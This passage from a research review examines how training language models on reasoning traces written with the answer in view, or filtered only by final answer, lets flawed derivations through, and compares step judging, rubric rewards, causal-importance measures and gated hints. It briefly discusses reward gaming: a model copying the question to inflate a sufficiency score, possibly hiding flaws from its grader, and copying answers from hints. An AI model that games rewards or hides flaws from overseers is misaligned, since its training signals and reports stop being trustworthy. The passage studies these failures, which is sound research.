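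So the findings are compatible, but nobody has shown which explanation is right. A direct test would repeat STaR's loop at a normal temperature with a controlled share of flawed derivations, while keeping the problems, trace lengths and number of examples the same. The corrupted-trace experiments already rule out the general claim that irrelevant reasoning always prevents a model from learning, but not Zelikman and colleagues' claim about their own procedure.

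### Students of a teacher that sees the solution

Kim and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between guided and unguided traces. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model write 800 correct solutions from the problem alone and 800 with a full solution and the thinking behind it in view. They then trained the same model on each set.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
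|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Unguided solutions | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| Guided solutions | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Both sets of traces would pass an answer filter, but only the guided set caused a large loss in performance. This comparison includes an answer-blind control, which Peng and colleagues did not have when they reported a fall in AIME scores.

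Kim and colleagues don't show that flawed derivations caused the harm, because they compared the length and tone of the solutions, not their soundness. The guided solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000. Kim and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of expressed uncertainty, which they consider useful for noticing and correcting mistakes. A student model that imitates a writer who already knows the solution may learn to stick with its first idea.

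The results from Li and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "wait" matter little in themselves. Removing all of them lowered the student model's score by only 3.3 points, whereas deleting the reasoning steps left it below its starting accuracy. Training on short worked solutions to the same problems also lowered its MATH-500 score, from 84.8% to 70.4%. The guided solutions may have done harm because they left out exploration and checking, which words like "wait" merely indicate.

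Kim and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes its trace unaided and only the teacher guiding it sees the solution. They found that it can also suppress uncertainty and hurt performance on harder problems. When the teacher saw the full solution, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40% and its AMC score by about 15%. GRPO raised both scores slightly, AIME from 54.7% to 56.0% and AMC from 89.3% to 91.1%.

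Showing the teacher only the finished solution, without the thinking, reduced the damage but still left the student scoring lower than before training. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, this version matched GRPO on the training problems, but its AIME 2024 score fell during training, a decline that the training score didn't show.

In chemistry, the same method produced shorter responses and rapid improvement. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of tasks. A confident shortcut works well when the training problems are narrow and the test resembles them, but the student more often needs to detect that an approach is failing when the problems are varied or the test is harder than the training.

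Other studies report gains from self-distillation in mathematics, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from giving the teacher the answer. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces the reference solution with one that reaches the model's most common answer. Giving the teacher only that answer produced about a third of the full gain, as did giving it a solution to a different problem. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the teacher reasoning about the problem being solved.

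*Learning from Self-Generated Responses* (2026) cites two analyses in which solutions to other problems helped about as much as the matching solution. If that holds widely, much of the apparent benefit of a known answer may come from showing the teacher any well-formed solution.

The choice of solution also affects the teacher. For the handshake problem, one valid reference might halve 5 × 4 and another might add 4 + 3 + 2 + 1. A student who has written only "Each person" could get different guidance depending on which one the teacher saw. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) found that swapping one valid reference for another could substantially change the teacher's targets, even when the problem and the unfinished student trace stayed the same. The paper's method shows the teacher several partial views of the solution and averages the results. This worked better than using the full reference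 across mathematics and science benchmarks.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, describes another remedy, which tries to remove the shortcut directly. It shows a second teacher the answer without the problem. That teacher's predictions can't come from reasoning about the problem, so the method subtracts their influence from the training signal. According to the review, the student then continues to express uncertainty. This result is about how the student writes, and a student that often expresses uncertainty can still write a flawed derivation.

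## Experiments that check or reward individual steps

An answer filter doesn't check the steps of a trace, so an obvious remedy is to check or reward them too. Researchers have had models judge each step, scored whole traces against a rubric, rewarded reasoning that the answer depends on, and translated steps into formal logic. Nearly all of this work uses traces whose writer couldn't see the answer. Of the training methods below, only *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* uses traces whose writer could see reference material, and on real models it checks the final answer and the format but not the steps. Skeleton-guided generation also starts from a visible answer, but it changes how the writer produces the trace and doesn't test whether the steps are true.

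### Judging each step

*Step-KTO* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds step judgments to KTO, the preference training method that Kadlčík and Štefánik used. The model writes eight solutions to each problem without seeing the answer, and a rule compares each final answer with the reference answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, is then given the reference solution and marks the intermediate steps as right or wrong.

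For each step, the method calculates how much more probable the step has become during training:

r = log [π(step | problem, earlier steps) / π₀(step | problem, earlier steps)]

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference copy. Training raises σ(β(r − z)) for a step marked right and σ(β(z − r)) for a step marked wrong. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply that value responds to changes in r − z, and z is a baseline for how far the model has drifted from the copy. The total loss is the sum of this step-level term and a similar term for the whole solution.

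The two terms can conflict. If a solution to the handshake problem counts only neighbours and gets 5 × 2 = 10, one term would make the whole solution more probable because its answer is right, while the other would make the step about two neighbours less probable.

Lin, Jin and colleagues report that accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 53.4% to 63.2% with one attempt per problem. They also report that the intermediate reasoning improved, which the accuracy figure alone can't show.

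The step judgments cover every step except the last. A trace could therefore get full credit on both checks even if its earlier steps were true but didn't establish the answer, and the known answer was simply copied into the final line. The judge also sees the reference solution. In the physics audit by Yeadon and colleagues, judges approved many false steps once they had a reference answer that agreed with the solution they were grading.

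When all eight attempts fail, STaR would generate a hinted trace. Step-KTO instead adds the reference solution to the training data as a positive example, so its results don't show how well step judgments work on rationalization.

A *process reward model*, which developers train to score individual steps, is a cheaper judge. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three of these models on solutions with correct answers, some with no errors and others with a mistake that was later corrected. The table gives the proportion of each group that the models judged correctly.

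| Process reward model | No errors | Error made, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

A developer who used such a model to clean a data set could discard many traces that contain a mistake and its later correction. The remaining traces would tend to be the confident, linear ones that Peng and colleagues consider poor training material.

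Part of the problem is how developers label the training data for these models. A common method has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step, and labels the step correct if any of the completions reaches the right answer. This applies an answer filter to each step. If a hinted trace opened with "There are ten handshakes", the method would label that unsupported line correct, because nearly every completion would end at 10. The labels also depend on which model writes the completions. When Yang and colleagues used two different models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps.

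Their alternative is a reasoning model that labels each step under two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a valid new approach is right. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on these labels had an F1 score of 0.828, against 0.768 for the best existing model. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true positives it finds. When the new model chose among 64 attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it reached 81.6% accuracy, against 77.8% for the next best. Yang and colleagues tested it only on solutions written without knowledge of the answer.

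### Scoring a whole trace against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the reward for a correct answer with a score for the whole trace. Their Rubric Reward Model works as follows:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each training problem. The criteria have to suit any valid method and target the six types of flaw in the taxonomy described earlier. The researchers discard problems where Gemini's own answer disagrees with the reference.
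2. The baseline model and Gemini write solutions, and Gemini scores them against the rubrics.
3. Qwen3-4B-Base learns to predict these scores, first from examples and then by reinforcement learning. Its reward is 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score| / 10, so predicting 7 when Gemini gave 10 earns 0.7.
4. The trained scorer reads a problem, its rubric and a new solution, writes an analysis and gives a score from 0 to 10. Divided by 10, that score becomes the reward for training another copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to solve problems.

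The sample rubric in Gemini's instructions is for a proof that four points form a square. It gives 1 point for a stated strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. Proving only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. A rubric for the handshake problem could award most of its points for counting every pair exactly once. Both 5 × 4 / 2 and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 could then earn full marks, but 5 × 2 couldn't.

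The scorer detected flawed derivations better than the alternatives Mang and colleagues tried. Its F1 was 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a Qwen3-4B model given only the list of flaw types, and 0.381 for a process reward model. But 17.6% of solutions with a perfect score of 10 were flawed.

The next table compares a model trained with rubric rewards to one trained only on final answers. *Verified Pass@1024* counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has the right answer and no flaw that Gemini can find.

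| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verified Pass@1024, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap between standard and verified scores | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the outcome | 67 | 118 |
| Correct answers in the human-checked sample | 403 | 457 |
| Flawed, according to people | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
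| Flawed, according to Gemini | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |

The first row shows a rise from about 8 of the 30 AIME problems to about 19, and miracle steps fell by 71%. But Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model and judged the final test. Its instructions for the test listed the same six types of flaw that had shaped the rubrics. If Gemini consistently overlooks some kind of flaw, that flaw neither reduces the model's reward in training nor lowers its test result.

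The human-checked sample gives some evidence that the rubric-trained model did not learn to hide its flaws from Gemini. Among solutions that people considered flawed, Gemini approved 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained model and 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained one. If the rubric-trained model had learned to hide its flaws, Gemini should have approved more of its flawed solutions. The human verdicts weren't fully independent, though, because Gemini had drafted the annotators' list of flaws.

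Gemini approved only about 3% of the solutions that people considered flawed, but that doesn't guarantee a reliable Verified Pass@1024, because a problem counts as solved if Gemini approves even one of the attempts that reach the right answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem 100 times, each time with a flawed derivation. If Gemini's mistakes were independent, it would approve at least one of the 100 with a probability of about 95%. Its mistakes are probably not independent, since the same flaw may recur in many attempts.

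The last two rows of the table are more relevant to training data. The flawed share fell from 38% to 33% when people graded the solutions, a difference small enough to be chance, and barely changed when Gemini graded them. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions (304 versus 251), mainly because it solved more problems. Filtering its output by answer would still have kept about one flawed derivation for every two sound ones.

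The 71% drop in miracle steps applies only to flaws that the rubrics could detect, which explains why it seems to conflict with these shares. Mang and colleagues left flawed solutions out of the count if Gemini had given them a perfect score, reasoning that a rubric reward can't correct those.

The kinds of flaw also changed. On the problem about a point that moves six times, the outcome-trained model had reached the right answer by luck. The rubric-trained model worked out that one application turns (x, y) into (−x, −y + 2) and used this to prove the answer, but it then made an arithmetic slip while checking its result, writing (7, 1) for (7, 3). Most readers would much prefer this solution to the lucky one, even though both count equally toward the flawed share.

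Mang and colleagues can't say how much of the benefit comes from rubrics and how much from having Gemini as a teacher, because they didn't test a reward based on Gemini's direct judgment of each step without a rubric. They estimate that this would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

A model can also write reasoning that does not affect its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) propose two measures that can serve as rewards.

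*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) tests whether the model needs its trace. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability that it gives the same answer it gave originally, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens. Then

CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and increases as they differ more. If a model assigns its answer a 95% probability before it starts reasoning and throughout, CIR is close to zero. If the probability stays at 10% until the reasoning is nearly complete and then jumps to 95%, CIR is high.

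*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) tests whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. A program deletes the answer wherever it appears in the trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the remaining text, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers only. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. They also trained a version of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version scored about 5 points higher on average than the reasoning one. On the other tasks, it scored 18 points lower. The written reasoning apparently contributed little to accuracy on the first group of tasks.

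They then added CIR or SR to the reward. Training on either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues measured again after removing paraphrases of the question, and some of the gain remained. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, a short round of supervised training on 64 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, followed by ordinary outcome rewards, raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65.

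Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. A model that really gets its answer by multiplying five people by two neighbours would have a high CIR, since its answer depends on that calculation. GPT-4o-mini could get 10 from "five people, two handshakes each" without seeing the question, and it would probably also get 10 with the question. SR would then be 1, even though the derivation is flawed.

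Yu and colleagues measured CIR on traces written by models that had not been given the answer. To use it on hinted traces, researchers would have to remove the hint from the prompt before measuring. Otherwise, the model would assign the answer a very high probability from the first token, and even a sound derivation would score close to zero.

### Checking steps with formal logic

A formal system accepts a step only if it follows from earlier statements by fixed rules, so confident wording can't affect the result. Yu and colleagues cite VeriCoT (2025) as an example of a system that translates the steps of a trace into formal statements and tests them for logical consistency. A program can then detect unsupported steps and steps that contradict each other.

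A prover can miss a false step if the formal translation leaves out a condition of the problem. If a trace states that five people each make two handshakes and nobody shares one, a prover can confirm that 5 × 2 = 10. To find the flaw, it also needs the condition that every pair of people shakes hands once. Each person then belongs to four pairs, which contradicts "two handshakes each".

A prover can also be too capable to detect missing justification. It could prove "Five people make ten pairs" instantly, so the line would pass even though the trace doesn't justify it. A formal audit of missing justification would need to limit how much work the prover may do between one line and the next. The maze and word-problem experiments described earlier avoided translation because their traces were already in a form that a program could check.

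### Hints with a gate

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, or RGPO, uses parts of the reference solution as hints and adjusts how much it reveals for each problem. The method divides each solution into N parts by character count and starts with one pass through the training problems without hints. The next pass reveals one more part of a problem's solution if every unaided attempt failed, or hides a part if at least one succeeded. The language-model experiments used three passes, so a problem could go from no hint to half the solution and then to all of it, up to 512 tokens.

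For a problem that needs a hint, the model makes four unaided attempts. It then makes four more with a prompt that includes the hint, one earlier attempt and that attempt's score. A gate keeps a guided response only if its reward exceeds that of every unaided attempt. As in STaR, the model trains on the accepted responses with the hint removed from the prompt. Those written with the full solution in the prompt are answer-conditioned traces.

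With Qwen2.5-3B, RGPO averaged 26.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, against 19.7% for ordinary GRPO and 21.8% for HINT, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. On MATH-500 alone, RGPO scored 55.2% and GRPO scored 44.0%. These scores don't measure whether the derivations were sound.

The ablations of the gate and the adaptive hints use a simulation without a language model. Each artificial problem requires a series of decisions, each with 16 options. A reasoned response earns a reward only if every decision is valid. The simulated model can also skip the reasoning and pick one of 100 answers directly. The reference solutions always contain bad advice on three of the eight hard types of decision.

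| Version | Accuracy, hard training problems | Accuracy, hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RGPO | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| RGPO without the gate | 18.7% | 12.8% |
| RGPO with the full hint always shown | 71.2% | 1.0% |

Without the gate, the model learned the mistakes in the reference solutions. With the full hint always visible, it could copy the answer, and a copied answer passed the gate because it was correct. The model learned many of the training answers this way, but on new problems it did no better than chance. RGPO limits copying by showing the full solution only after the model has failed to solve the problem with weaker hints.

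In another experiment, on a real model, giving full hints throughout training again led to high training rewards but poor results once the hints were gone. At first, the model often gave the correct answer in only a few tokens.

The gate screens out bad reasoning in the simulation because the reward there requires every decision to be valid. On real models, the reward depends only on the final answer and its format, so the gate is an answer filter with an extra condition. Correct formatting alone earns 0.1 out of 1, so by the stated rule a wrong answer could pass the gate if it was properly formatted and every unaided attempt had scored zero.

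### A worked check of one accepted trace

One of the accepted responses reproduced in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* has a flawed derivation. The problem is to find the smallest perfect square greater than 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square, and the answer is 36. The model had already reached 36 in an earlier attempt, which scored zero because the answer wasn't in the required box. The prompt for the guided response included that attempt and therefore the number 36, although nothing identified 36 as correct. The guided response put 36 in a box and passed the gate.

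A reader can test the derivation by covering every 36 in the response, then checking in order whether each line follows from the problem, standard facts or the lines above it.

| | Line of the response, condensed | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A perfect square is a product of primes with even exponents 2a₁, 2a₂ and so on. | Yes, this is a standard fact. |
| 2 | It has (2a₁ + 1)(2a₂ + 1)… factors. | Yes. |
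| 3 | For this number to be a square, its terms must be squares or pair up to form squares. | Loosely. It restates the requirement and rules nothing out. |
| 4 | Consider the smallest perfect square among the perfect numbers. | No. There isn't one, and perfect numbers have nothing to do with the problem. |
| 5 | The smallest perfect number is 6 = 2 × 3. | True but irrelevant. |
| 6 | The smallest relatively prime pair, ignoring multiples of 2, is 4 and 9. Their product is [covered]. | No. The derivation first needs the answer here. |
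| 7 | [Covered] = 2² × 3², which has 3 × 3 = 9 factors, a perfect square. | Yes, given the number from line 6. |
| 8 | So the smallest such square is [covered]. | No. The response never rules out smaller squares. |

A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller factors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, so all its factors, including itself, add up to twice the number, which is even. The factors of a square number add up to an odd number, so no square is perfect, and the search that starts in line 4 can't find one.

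Line 6 contradicts itself, since 4 is a multiple of 2. More importantly, the earlier lines don't lead to 4 and 9, since 4 and 25 would fit them equally well. The product of 4 and 25 is 100, or 2² × 5², which also has nine factors, so line 7 would work just as well with the wrong answer.

The derivation needs the answer at line 6, but that alone doesn't make it flawed, because later lines could still justify the number. Line 7 provides half of the justification by showing that 36 meets the condition, but the claim in line 8 that 36 is the smallest such number has no support.

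Lines 1 and 2 are enough to finish the proof. If the square has only one prime factor, 2a₁ + 1 must itself be a perfect square. The smallest odd square above 1 is 9, so a₁ is at least 4 and the number is at least 2⁸ = 256. If the square has two or more prime factors, it is at least 2² × 3² = 36, which has nine factors, so 36 is the smallest. A writer who had seen the answer could also have produced this proof, and it would pass the same check with every 36 covered.
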